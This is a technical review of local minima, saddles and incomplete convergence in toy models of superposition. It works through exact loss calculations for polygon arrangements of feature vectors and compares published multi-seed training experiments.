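# Local minima and incomplete convergence in toy models of superposition

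## The toy model and what counts as a failed run

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, which the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. When one of two overlapping features is present, it also changes the readout of the other. The network can still benefit from overlap if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

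In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data to demonstrate superposition. The trained networks stored their features as regular shapes (opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra), which are what the toy models are best known for. Elhage and colleagues remark that training often fails to find the optimal solution, and that models with two dimensions, the easiest to draw, were much harder to train than models with three.

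### The model and its loss

The input is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density is 1−S. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice.

A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input to m numbers, with m smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, expands those m numbers back to n. The model then adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

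x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction and length that the model gives to feature i. Written out for one feature, the output is

x'_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

so feature i comes back scaled by the squared length of its own column, plus a contribution from every other active feature whose column is not at right angles to it. Training adjusts W and b by gradient descent, in small downhill steps from a random start, to reduce the weighted squared error

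L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. When all importances and all sparsities are equal, the features are identical as far as the loss is concerned.

Without the ReLU the model is linear, and its loss has a simple form, which Elhage and colleagues adapt from earlier work on linear networks:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

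*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit. The error on a feature falls as its column approaches length 1. The second sum is interference, the error that a feature causes in the outputs of others. Superposition needs the ReLU because, in the linear model, interference always adds more loss than representing an extra feature removes, so the best solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

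### Why one active feature at a time dominates

The effect of the ReLU is easiest to see after sorting inputs by how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

L = (1−S)ⁿ L_n + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + Sⁿ L_0

where L_k collects the error on inputs with exactly k nonzero features. Take five features at a density of 0.05. About 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have one active feature, and just over 2% have two or more. At a density of 0.5 the last group makes up 81%.

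Empty inputs are the most common, but they contribute only a penalty on positive biases, and a model with no positive bias pays nothing there. That leaves L_1:

L_1 = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The two sums are feature benefit and interference again. But now the interference sits inside a ReLU. If two columns point more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, the ReLU returns zero, and zero is the right answer for a feature that is absent. Negative interference is therefore free when only one feature is active. A negative bias extends the exemption to small positive overlaps, at the price of also shrinking the feature's own output, which a longer column can partly make up.

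An antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, still produces errors on some inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case where each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p. The model makes an error only when both features are on, because they cancel and it outputs zero, so the total expected error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

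High sparsity in this sense depends on n as well as S. A model with 400 features at a density of 0.05 has 20 active features on an average input, far more than one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that L_1 remains a useful guide in such models because each feature tends to interfere with only a few others, and features that interfere are still rarely active together. They infer this from the solutions they observed and do not prove it. Most exact results for two-dimensional models assume the one-active-feature limit, in which every input that matters has a single nonzero feature.

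### Reading the pictures

With m = 2, each of the n feature columns is a point in the plane, usually drawn as an arrow from the origin. Rotating or reflecting all the arrows together leaves every dot product W_i·W_j unchanged, and the output depends on W only through those dot products, so the transformed matrix computes the same function. If the features are identical, swapping two columns along with their biases relabels the features without changing the loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use both symmetries to put every solution into a standard order before comparing it with others. The geometry of a toy model should therefore mean the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, not their orientation or labels.

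For five identical features in two dimensions at a density of 0.05, Elhage and colleagues report a regular pentagon. Another run might end with four arrows in a square, which is two antipodal pairs at right angles, and a zero column for the fifth feature. In the limit where only one feature is active at a time, Chen and colleagues give the pentagon's columns a length of 1.17 and its biases a value of −0.28. When one feature is fully on, its own output is then about 1.09 instead of 1, its two neighbours' outputs are about 0.14 instead of 0, and the other two outputs are zero. The square has four columns of length 1 and zero biases, so it reproduces four features perfectly and misses the fifth altogether. That one large error outweighs the pentagon's small errors on all five features. By the formula that Chen and colleagues derive, a square whose fifth output is stuck at zero has about four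 times the pentagon's loss.

A common way to put a number on such arrangements is feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In an antipodal pair of unit columns, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so D_i = 1/2. In a pentagon, two of the other four columns lie at 72 degrees to W_i and two at 144 degrees, with squared cosines of 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is therefore the squared length times 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so D_i = 2/5.

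Feature dimensionality helps identify a shape but does not show which shape is better. The pentagon's five features have 2/5 each, while the square's four have 1/2 each and its missing feature has 0, so both total 2. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues include in their survey. Both solutions therefore use the space fully, even though one is much worse than the other.

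### Four explanations for an odd picture

If a run with five identical, very sparse features ends in the square, it may look like a failure. An unexpected arrangement can have at least four causes: a worse local minimum, a saddle or flat region where training has stalled, a run stopped too early, or a solution that looks irregular but has the best possible loss. A longer run may fix a stall or an early stop, but it won't change the other two.

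A local minimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, though a distant setting may be better. The square is a local minimum if the missing feature has a negative bias. In the one-active-feature limit, the four stored features already have zero error, so their error cannot fall. The fifth output is negative before the ReLU and zero after it on every input. A small enough change to the weights keeps it negative before the ReLU, so the error on the fifth feature does not change either. Gradient descent therefore never brings the feature back, however long it runs. Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, saw the same thing in trained models with six on-or-off features and two dimensions, using 200 seeds (random starts) for each setting. Features that began with a short column and a large negative bias generally stayed unused to the end, and these seemed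 to be the main reason random starts had higher loss on average than runs begun at a hexagon.

If the missing feature has a small positive bias instead, the arrows stay where they were, but the fifth output is now above zero. Changes can then pass through the ReLU, and training may find a way to lower the loss. Points like this can be saddles, where the gradient is zero and some small changes lower the loss while others raise it, or they can lie in nearly flat regions that gradient descent crosses very slowly. Chen and colleagues started six-feature models near a square and recorded runs in which the loss stayed level, with the columns in a square and one spare bias positive, then dropped suddenly as a pentagon formed. A plot of the arrows during the plateau would show the same square as a plot from a permanently stuck run, because the two runs differ in their biases, which arrow plots leave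 out.

A run can also end while the loss is still going down. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a clean example in a case where the right answer was known beforehand. With 20 features and 20 dimensions there is no reason to share, and every feature should get a dimension of its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features at a sparsity of 0.95 and 82% at 0.99 appeared to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps none did, in any of three seeds, and the loss was close to zero. Bal puts the delay down to sparsity itself: a rare feature turns up in few training batches, so the model gets few chances to correct its column. Sparse settings are also where superposition is supposed to appear, which makes this an especially easy mistake. (Bal's printed formula for feature dimensionality omits the rescaling to length 1, and a nearly vanished column can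 then score 1 where the original definition gives almost 0. The recovery at 8,000 steps does not hang on this, because near-zero loss with 20 dimensions for 20 features is evidence enough.)

The obvious way to check whether a run has finished converging is to train for longer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) does this for a much larger toy model, with 10,000 features in 200 dimensions. It reports that the loss levels off before the learning rate reaches its final value, stays constant over the last 5,000 steps, and does not change when training continues to 50,000 steps. Ten seeds agree closely at the settings where the check was repeated. This is good evidence that the runs had converged, but weaker evidence that they found the best solution, since they could all be stuck at a similar loss that is not the lowest possible.

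Some solutions look irregular but are not failures. The simplest case has three features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that three unit columns at 120 degrees, with zero biases, recover any single active feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. The same argument applies to any three unit columns at least 90 degrees apart, including a T made of an antipodal pair and one column perpendicular to it. In the limit where only one feature is active at a time, the triangle and the T both have exactly zero loss, so their losses can differ only on inputs with several active features. Similarly, a pentagon in a six-feature model can have a short sixth column pointing in almost any direction. If negative biases cancel that column's overlaps, the loss is the same as without it. Chen and colleagues show irregular versions of several known solutions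 with the same loss as the regular versions.

The best arrangement may also be irregular because the features are not identical. Elhage and colleagues varied the density of one feature out of five and found that the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the lowest-loss solution became a square with the rare feature at zero. With five equal features, the same arrangement would be a failed run, so a plot of the arrows isn't enough to identify a failure without knowing the feature densities.

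### What the pictures get used for

Readers mostly look to these pictures for a general lesson about how networks organise what they represent. Elhage and colleagues encourage this by describing preferences, such as that correlated features "prefer to be orthogonal". Such a statement means that one arrangement has lower loss than the alternatives, so a trained model supports it only if training reached that arrangement. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the well-known phase diagrams, which show which strategy appears at each sparsity and importance. Diagrams made from trained models record where training ended up, which may not be the optimum.

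In one example in *Toy Models of Superposition*, six features come in three correlated pairs, and the two features of a pair are always active together. In most of the pictures, the six columns form a hexagon with partners side by side. In some, a pair has merged into a single direction, which Elhage and colleagues attribute in the caption to an optimisation failure. They later make the features denser and pairs merge again, but this time they interpret the merging as a real trade-off between superposition and principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression. Both interpretations may well be right, since the density differs. But a reader could not tell from the drawing of a merged pair alone whether the merging came from a failure of training or from the loss itself.

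## What exact calculation shows about the loss surface

For very small toy models, researchers can write the loss as an explicit formula and look for its minima without training. Each local minimum is a place where gradient descent can stop, and the formula gives the exact loss there. Researchers can therefore distinguish the minima of the loss surface from the points a particular optimiser reaches.

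### Two features in one dimension

The smallest model that can show superposition has two features and one dimension, so its matrix W consists of two numbers, w₁ and w₂. Elhage and colleagues compared three natural solutions: keep the first feature (1, 0), keep the second (0, 1), or store both as an antipodal pair (1, −1).

Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved this model exactly, without the bias, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He represented the zeros in the input as spikes in the probability distribution and replaced the ReLU with an integral over only those inputs where its argument is positive. This gives a formula for the whole loss surface.

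McGrath found a minimum that was not among the three solutions. Both weights have the same sign and a size of about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the model stores the sum of the two features and cannot separate them. He calls this the "confused feature" solution. It appears when sparsity is low and both features matter. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the surface has two distinct minima, even after counting W and −W as the same solution. Near the point where the best solution changes, the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction than the other minimum, so most random starts could lead to the worse solution.

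The case of equal importance is simple enough to calculate by hand. Let p be the density. The expected squared errors, summed over both features, are:

- confused features (0.71, 0.71): p/3 − p²/4
- antipodal pair (1, −1): p²/3
- one feature dropped (1, 0): p/3

The confused solution comes from ordinary linear compression. If both weights are positive, the input to the ReLU is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the model is linear. The best linear solution for two identical nonnegative features is an equal mixture of them. At high density this is also the best solution overall. Its loss equals that of the antipodal solution at p = 4/7 if the antipodal weights have length exactly 1, or at about p = 0.58 if they have their best length.

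At low density the confused solution is much worse than the antipodal pair, but it is still a local minimum. With p = 0.05 its loss is 0.0160, against 0.0008 for the antipodal pair. Moving from one to the other requires a weight to pass through zero, where the loss is at least p/3, so a barrier of height p²/4 separates them. At p = 0.05 the barrier is only 0.0006, but gradient descent with small steps and exact gradients never crosses it. If one weight is positive and the other is just above zero, gradient descent increases the smaller one, because this lowers the loss on inputs where both features are active. Every start with two weights of the same sign and a sum of squares below 2 therefore ends in the confused solution. With small random weights, at least half of all starts end there, with a loss about 19 times that of the best solution.

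This calculation ignores the full model's bias and covers only one dimension, where a column can change direction only by shrinking to zero and growing again on the other side. In two dimensions a column can rotate instead, so the same trap need not exist. McGrath expected multiple minima in larger models too, but his formula does not cover them.

### The loss in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues derived an exact loss for the full model, including biases, in the one-active-feature limit. They write c for the number of features, any of which is equally likely to be the active one. The population loss, meaning the expected loss over all inputs, is

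L = H / (3c)

where H is a sum of c terms, one for each output. The factor 3c makes H easy to interpret. A feature is the active one on 1/c of the inputs, and its average squared value is then 1/3. If its output is always zero, its term in H is exactly 1. H therefore measures the total error in units of one completely missed feature.

For a represented feature i with column length l and a bias b between −l² and 0, the term is

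H_i = (1−l²)² − 3(1−l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l² + Σ_j (g_j + b)³ / g_j

Here g_j is the dot product W_i·W_j, and the sum includes only the other features j for which g_j > −b. The terms before the sum are the error on feature i when it is active, and the sum is the error in output i when some other feature is active.

With the square's unit columns and zero biases, every part of the formula vanishes, so a represented feature adds nothing to H.

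For the pentagon, Chen and colleagues give a vector length of l = 1.17046 and a bias of b = −0.28230. Each feature overlaps positively only with its two neighbours at 72 degrees, by l² cos 72° = 1.370 × cos 72° = 0.423. The bias cancels most of this overlap, and the two neighbours add 2 × (0.423 − 0.282)³/0.423 = 0.0133 to the loss. The feature's own error adds 0.0342, partly because the negative bias keeps its output at zero until its value exceeds 0.21. The total loss is 0.0475 per feature.

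In a hexagon, l = 1.32053 and b = −0.61814. The neighbours are closer, at 60 degrees, with an overlap of 0.872. They add 0.0375 to the loss, and the feature's own error adds 0.1071, for a total of 0.1446. The bias must be much more negative to suppress interference, so the model outputs zero for feature values below 0.35.

An unused feature with a zero column and a negative bias adds 1 to the loss. With a positive bias b, its output is b on every input, and its term becomes 1 − 3b + 3cb². This is lowest when b is the feature's average value over all inputs, 1/(2c). The term is then 1 − 3/(4c), or 0.875 with six features and 0.85 with five.

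### The catalogue of polygons

Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features in two dimensions. Critical points, which include minima and saddles, are parameter settings where the gradient is zero. Each family's label starts with the number of corners in the polygon. Each plus sign after the number stands for an unused feature with the positive bias 1/(2c), and any other unused features have negative biases. For example, 5 is a pentagon whose sixth feature has a negative bias, and in 5+ that bias is 1/12.

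Minus signs appear only on squares. Each one marks a dead corner, a feature whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. A square in a six-feature model can have zero, one or two plus signs and between zero and four minus signs, which gives 15 families. The other three families are 5, 5+ and 6.

The terms calculated above are enough to work out the losses of the main families by dividing H by 18:

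| Label | Contributions to H | H | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two unused at 1 | 2 | 0.1111 |
| 4+ | one unused at 1, one at 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.1042 |
| 4++ | two unused at 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.0972 |
| 5 | five at 0.0475, one unused at 1 | 1.237 | 0.0687 |
| 5+ | five at 0.0475, one unused at 0.875 | 1.112 | 0.0618 |
| 6 | six at 0.1446 | 0.867 | 0.0482 |

The calculation reproduces the values that Chen and colleagues report for 4+ (0.10417), 5 (0.06874), 5+ (0.06180) and 6 (0.04819). The square's loss is 2/18, or about 0.1111. Each dead corner adds another 1/18, so the worst family, which has no live outputs, has a loss of 1/3.

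With five features, the divisor is 15. The pentagon's loss is 5 × 0.0475/15 = 0.0158, and the square's is 1/15 = 0.0667, or 0.0567 if the unused feature has its best positive bias. These also match the published values. Getting stuck in a polygon with one corner too few multiplies the loss by 4.2 with five features, but only by 1.4 with six.

The difference keeps shrinking as features are added. Chen and colleagues also give H for the regular heptagon (1.7487) and octagon (2.7731), and the same arithmetic then gives losses for seven and eight features:

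| Features | All in one regular polygon | One unused, negative bias | One unused, best positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0667 | 0.0567 |
| 6 | 0.0482 | 0.0687 | 0.0618 |
| 7 | 0.0833 | 0.0889 | 0.0838 |
| 8 | 0.1155 | 0.1145 | 0.1106 |

With seven features, the heptagon's loss is less than 1% lower than that of a hexagon with one unused feature, if the unused feature has its best bias. With eight, a heptagon with one unused feature has a lower loss than the octagon, because every extra corner makes all the others worse. Going from a square to a pentagon adds 0.24 to H, the sixth corner adds 0.63, the seventh 0.88 and the eighth 1.02, while leaving a feature out never adds more than 1.

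A missing feature is not by itself evidence that training failed, even when all features are identical and extremely sparse. With five or six features it is evidence of failure, because a known arrangement that includes all of them has a lower loss. With eight features, a run that ends in the octagon has a higher loss than one that drops a feature. The catalogue doesn't rule out that some irregular arrangement of eight columns might have a lower loss than both.

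### Flat regions

A local minimum can be a flat region rather than a single point. Chen and colleagues prove that, near a pentagon in a six-feature model whose unused feature has a negative bias, H equals the H of the five-feature pentagon plus 1. This expression does not include the unused feature's two-coordinate column or its bias, so these three numbers can vary within limits without changing the loss.

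As in the square with a missing fifth feature, the ReLU holds the unused output at zero, so its error has no gradient. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck permanently anywhere in this region. The run has converged in the sense that its gradient is exactly zero, but it is not at a strict minimum, where every small change would raise the loss.

The formula also determines how long the leftover column can be. Its overlap with each pentagon column must stay below 0.282, the amount that the pentagon's biases cancel. A column pointing in any direction can therefore have a length of up to 0.24 without changing the loss, and one pointing midway between two corners can have a length of up to 0.30. Its own bias must also be negative enough to cancel the same overlaps. An informal guide in the appendix by Chen and colleagues allows lengths up to √0.282 = 0.53, which is too high. A column of length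 0.5 pointing at a corner would have an overlap of 0.59 with that corner's column, so the corner's output would no longer be zero.

A plot of such a solution shows five long arrows and one short arrow about a fifth as long. Further training will not remove the short arrow, at least in the one-active-feature limit.

In a square, the unused column is less free because the corners have zero bias and cannot cancel any positive overlap with it. If the other columns stay fixed, an unused column of length r adds r² to H, and gradient descent shrinks it towards zero. Only its negative bias can vary freely. The square still cannot recover the missing feature, because that feature's own error provides no gradient to oppose the shrinking.

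When a corner of the square is dead, its feature's output is always zero, so its column doesn't need a particular length. If two neighbouring corners are dead, a quarter of the plane has no positive overlap with the two live columns. Dead and unused columns can lie in that quarter at various lengths and angles without changing the loss, provided their biases are negative enough. The plot may look like an unfinished run, even though the gradient is exactly zero.

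Conversely, a plot of the columns can look perfect when the solution is bad. Four features in two dimensions can be stored as a square of unit columns, and with zero biases the loss is zero. If one bias is changed to −1.5, that feature's output becomes ReLU(x − 1.5), which is zero for every x between 0 and 1. The model then misses the feature completely and the loss rises to 1/12, or about 0.083, although the arrows in the plot are unchanged. Gradient descent cannot repair this either.

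An unused feature with a zero column and a negative bias outputs zero however many other features are active. The exact loss values in the tables change at higher densities, but the unused feature's own error still gives it no gradient.

### Does a positive bias let the missing feature return?

A positive bias lets gradients through the ReLU again, but this does not guarantee that the feature will come back. To see whether it will, give the unused feature a small column of length r in some direction e, and leave everything else unchanged. To second order in r, H changes by

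3b r (e·Σ_j W_j) + [Σ_j (e·W_j)² − 2 + 3b] r² + leakage

where the sums run over the other columns and b is the unused feature's bias. The −2 is the benefit of starting to reproduce the feature. The sum of squares is the cost of letting other features disturb its output, which was constant before. Leakage is the error that the new column causes in the other outputs.

For a regular polygon, the columns sum to zero, so the term proportional to r disappears. With six features and b = 1/12, the bracket becomes Σ_j (e·W_j)² − 1.75. The outcome depends on how large the existing columns' components along e are.

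In the 5+ solution, the sum of squares is (5/2) × 1.370 = 3.42 in every direction. The pentagon's negative biases prevent any leakage from a small enough column. H therefore rises by 1.67r², so the feature does receive a gradient, and gradient descent pushes its new column back to zero.

This expansion changes only one column, and changing several at once might still lower the loss. Chen and colleagues rule this out by calculating the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, at 5+. One eigenvalue is zero, because rotating all the columns together doesn't change the loss, and the rest are positive. So 5+ is a strict local minimum apart from rotation. Its loss is 28% higher than the hexagon's, and gradient descent with small enough steps cannot leave it.

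The pentagons 5 and 5+ can have identical arrows, but they trap training in different ways. In 5, the missing feature's parameters can drift without changing the loss. In 5+, any drift away from the zero column or the best bias raises the loss, so gradient descent reverses it.

By contrast, a single antipodal pair is a saddle point in a model where one unused feature has the bias 1/12 and the other three have zero columns and negative biases. The direction perpendicular to the pair is empty, so the sum of squares there is zero. Adding a column in that direction causes no leakage and lowers H by 1.75r². A small random push is therefore enough for training to start representing the feature.

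The 4+ solution is harder to classify. The square's sum of squares is 2 in every direction, so the bracket is +0.25. Leakage adds another 1, because the corners have no negative bias to absorb it. Growing the missing column on its own therefore raises H by 1.25r². Yet this kind of square turned into a pentagon when Chen and colleagues trained the model. Other parameters must have changed at the same time, or the noise from training on a finite sample must have helped.

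An ordinary Hessian cannot distinguish between these explanations. At a square, some overlaps are exactly zero, which is where the ReLU switches on, so the second derivatives depend on the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues show that the gradient is zero at 4+ but do not determine whether 4+ is a local minimum.

The term proportional to r also shows a problem with part of the catalogue. Eight of the 18 families combine an unused feature that has a positive bias with at least one dead corner. Chen and colleagues let the dead corner's column have any length below a limit set by its bias. By this calculation, however, such a point is critical only if its columns sum to zero, because otherwise the unused feature has a nonzero gradient. If the dead corner's column is shorter than the one opposite, the columns may not sum to zero. The gradient is small, at most about 0.014 in L when a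 single dead column has zero length, so a run could still spend a long time near such a point.

### What the calculations prove

For four features in two dimensions, the square is a global minimum because its loss is zero and the loss cannot be negative.

For larger polygons, Chen and colleagues set the gradient to zero, which leaves two polynomial equations for the shared column length and bias. They solved these numerically and found regular polygons with five, six, seven and eight corners, all local minima when every feature is a corner. For every number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four, they found no solution of the required form. They conjecture that this pattern continues indefinitely, and that regular polygons exist as critical points for larger multiples of four.

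The hexagon has the lowest loss in the catalogue for six features, but these results do not prove that it is the global minimum, although descriptions of the model often call it that. Chen and colleagues say that they do not claim to have found every critical point. Their sampling experiments favour the hexagon when the dataset is large, which is good evidence that no better arrangement is easy to find. The pentagon has the same status for five features. A proof would need to exclude irregular arrangements, including ones where the columns have different lengths and the represented features have different biases.

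The existing results are enough to identify many failed runs, because finding one solution with lower loss proves that a run's solution is suboptimal. For example, the hexagon has lower loss than 5+, so a six-feature run that ends at 5+ has failed to find the global minimum, even if the hexagon is not that minimum either.

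## What repeated training runs end in

Exact formulas show where training can stop, but not how often it stops at each place. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about geometric bounds, which limit the possible arrangements without predicting which one training produces. To measure how often each outcome occurs, researchers train the same model many times from different random starts and compare the results.

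### One feature becomes rarer

In the central experiment of this kind, Elhage and colleagues vary the density of one of five features in two dimensions while keeping the other four at 0.05. If the fifth feature is more common than the others, the other four columns move away from it. If it is rarer, they move closer to it, until at about 2.5 times rarer the best solution changes from the pentagon to the square.

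Elhage and colleagues fitted the model several times at each density and plotted the worse solutions along with the best. The losses fall on separate curves, one for each geometry. The pentagon and square curves cross at the density where the best solution changes. Each curve continues past the crossing, into the range where its geometry is no longer optimal, because some runs there still ended in that geometry. Elhage and colleagues explain in the caption that gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries and so often produces non-optimal solutions.

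The exact losses in the limit of one active feature help explain why the curves cross. Here ρ is the density of the fifth feature divided by that of the others, and a loss of 1 corresponds to completely missing one feature of ordinary density. The square misses only the fifth feature, so its loss is ρ. In a regular pentagon, each feature adds 0.0475 when it is active, so the total is 0.0475 × (4 + ρ). At ρ = 1, the pentagon's loss is 0.24 and the square's is 1. As ρ falls, the square's loss drops about 20 times as fast as the pentagon's, and the two are equal at ρ ≈ 0.2.

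That would put the change at at least five times rarer, because a real pentagon can lower its loss by stretching. The reported figure of 2.5 probably differs because the experiment isn't in the limit. At a density of 0.05, about a tenth of the non-empty inputs have two or more active features. These inputs raise the pentagon's loss more than the square's, because every pair of active features produces some error in a pentagon, while only opposite pairs do in a square. A rough estimate that includes these inputs, with the pentagon's columns held fixed, puts the change at about three times rarer.

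### Why the crossing shows a first-order change

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change, not in the strict physical sense, which requires an infinitely large system. They call this change first-order, meaning that the lowest achievable loss is continuous but its slope jumps where the loss curves of two solutions cross at an angle and one replaces the other as the best.

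If the change were gradual instead, the fifth feature's column would shrink smoothly to zero as the feature became rarer, while the other four spread into a square. The pentagon would then turn into the square along a single curve, and there would be no density at which both shapes were possible outcomes of training.

If every run had found the best solution, the plot would follow the square's loss curve up to the crossing and the pentagon's after it. With a limited number of densities and some noise in the losses, a reader might mistake the kink at the crossing for a smooth bend. The failed runs rule this out because they show both geometries at the same density, with different losses. They also let a reader trace each curve through the crossing.

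Exact results make it plausible that the pentagon and the square can each persist at densities where the other has lower loss. At equal densities in the one-active-feature limit, the regular pentagon is a strict local minimum up to rotation, so a small change in one feature's density moves the minimum slightly but doesn't remove it. The square can persist because a missing feature with a negative bias receives no gradient. The experiment adds evidence that some ordinary training runs end in each geometry.

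Elhage and colleagues do not give the number of runs at each density or the share that ended on each curve. Their scatter plot of losses is enough to locate where the curves cross, but it doesn't show how often runs ended on each one, because many runs with the same loss can look like a single point.

### Two dimensions and three

In a note on reproducing the experiment, Elhage and colleagues warn that models with two hidden dimensions are easier to study but "a lot harder" to optimise than models with three. They had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. They don't explain the difference or report success rates for either case.

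A natural explanation is that columns in a plane block each other's movement, since two columns of similar length can swap places only by pointing in the same direction at some moment. If both have length 1 and zero bias, each feature then fully activates the other's output, which adds as much loss as missing two features. In three dimensions, one column can go around the other.

The confused-feature solution, with two features in one dimension, is a proven trap of this kind one dimension lower.

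But the explanation doesn't fit the experiment that the warning accompanies. Four of the experiment's five features are identical, so every order of the five columns around the circle is equally good and no column needs to pass another. For a run stuck in the square, the difficulty is instead that the fifth column has to grow from zero in a space that the other four already fill.

Escaping the local minimum is not necessarily easier in three dimensions. The three-dimensional counterpart of the square is the octahedron, with six unit columns in three antipodal pairs. Suppose a seventh feature has a zero column and its best positive bias. Growing its column to a small length r, with everything else fixed, raises the loss by about 1.2r² times the loss from missing one feature. For a fifth column in a square, the increase is 1.3r² times that loss. By this measure the two minima are almost equally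 hard to escape, although the calculation ignores escapes that move several columns at once.

The number of features per dimension may affect training more than the freedom the weights have to move. When only one feature is active at a time, m dimensions can store up to 2m features without error, as m antipodal pairs. Five features therefore fit in three dimensions but not in two. Adding a dimension while keeping the number of features the same would make the model easier to train even if the extra freedom to move had no effect.

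The three-dimensional runs that Elhage and colleagues describe in more detail have the same ambiguity. They trained models on six features, in two correlated sets of three, and found that the octahedron was a strong attractor. Training reached it by a few routes, some passing through an intermediate shape and some going directly to antipodal pairs. Six is the number of features that three dimensions can hold without error when one is active at a time.

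No published experiment appears to have tested the passing explanation. One test would compare five features in two dimensions with seven in three, since both models have one feature too many. Another would use correlated features, whose order around the circle does affect the loss, and start some runs with the columns in the wrong order. If the main obstacle is that columns cannot pass each other, those runs should stay stuck in two dimensions and recover in three.

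### Counting outcomes across seeds

Neubauer and Assis ran the largest set of repeated runs in two dimensions. They trained six-feature models at ten sparsity levels from two kinds of start, one at a hexagon and the other near a square with random noise. They used 200 seeds for each combination, for a total of 4,000 runs. Each run lasted 20,000 passes through 1,024 fixed examples. Every step used all the examples, so there was no noise from random batches.

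With Neubauer and Assis's data, the hexagon can reconstruct a single active feature without error. If the columns have length √2 and every bias is −1, the active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, and its neighbours, at 60 degrees, have an output of 1 − 1 = 0. Neubauer and Assis report that the hexagon is the optimal solution at sparsities from 0.964 to 1.

They say that runs started near a square rarely found the hexagon. At a sparsity of 0.993, apparently none of the 200 runs did. They describe the lowest-loss run as a pentagon whose sixth column had collapsed to nearly zero. A pentagon that misses a feature fails on about a sixth of these inputs, so a converged hexagon would have had a much lower loss. The highest-loss run at that sparsity never left the square.

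Those counts depend on the starting arrangement and the step size. Because the runs began near a square, the counts measure how often training escapes from a bad arrangement, not how often it fails from an ordinary random start. Neubauer and Assis used a step size of 0.005, and Neubauer found in a few extra runs that 0.05 would have produced more hexagons.

At lower sparsities the best shape changes, as it does in the five-feature experiment. The lowest-loss solution is a pentagon at a sparsity of 0.938 and a square at 0.811. At 0.892 both shapes occur, but the loss varies more among runs with the same shape than between the two shapes. Near a sparsity where the best shape changes, one pentagon with a lower loss than one square is therefore weak evidence that the pentagon is better.

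Neubauer and Assis plot the share of runs in each polygon over training, but they do not give the percentages in the text. They have published the weights from all their runs, so another researcher could calculate the percentages without training any models.

*Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a smaller replication by Shreyans Jain, gives more direct evidence that the outcome depends on the starting point. Jain trained models to represent six equally important features in two dimensions at a density of 0.057. (He calls this number the sparsity, but his description only makes sense if it is the density.) Some seeds ended in a pentagon and others in a hexagon. In a pentagon run, the feature that the model failed to learn had a high loss but received only small gradients throughout training.

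Jain then replaced that one feature's starting weights with the same feature's starting weights from a run that had ended in a hexagon. He left the other five columns as they were and trained again, and this time the run ended in a hexagon. Because he changed only one column, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between seeds and outcomes would be, although he shows the result for only one pair of seeds.

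Jain attributes the stuck feature to a saddle point. The small gradients are consistent with that explanation, but also with a local minimum in which a negative bias keeps the feature's output at zero. Jain does not report the bias, which would help distinguish the two.

It is also unclear whether Jain's hexagon or his pentagon with one feature missing is the failure. In the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, the hexagon has the lower loss. At the feature density Jain used, however, about 14% of non-empty inputs have two or more active features, and the hexagon has the higher loss on those inputs. Jain also works through a simplified derivation, from a notebook shared by Anthropic, in which representing five features is optimal, and Elhage and colleagues remark in a caption that models will not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. Jain gives per-feature losses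 but not each run's total loss, which would settle the question for those runs.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected the result. Jain compared plain stochastic gradient descent with RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Plain gradient descent left features unlearned and produced no superposition with every setting he tried. The other three produced superposition, but the same seed could end in a hexagon with one optimiser and a pentagon with another. He doesn't count how often each outcome occurred with any of the optimisers.

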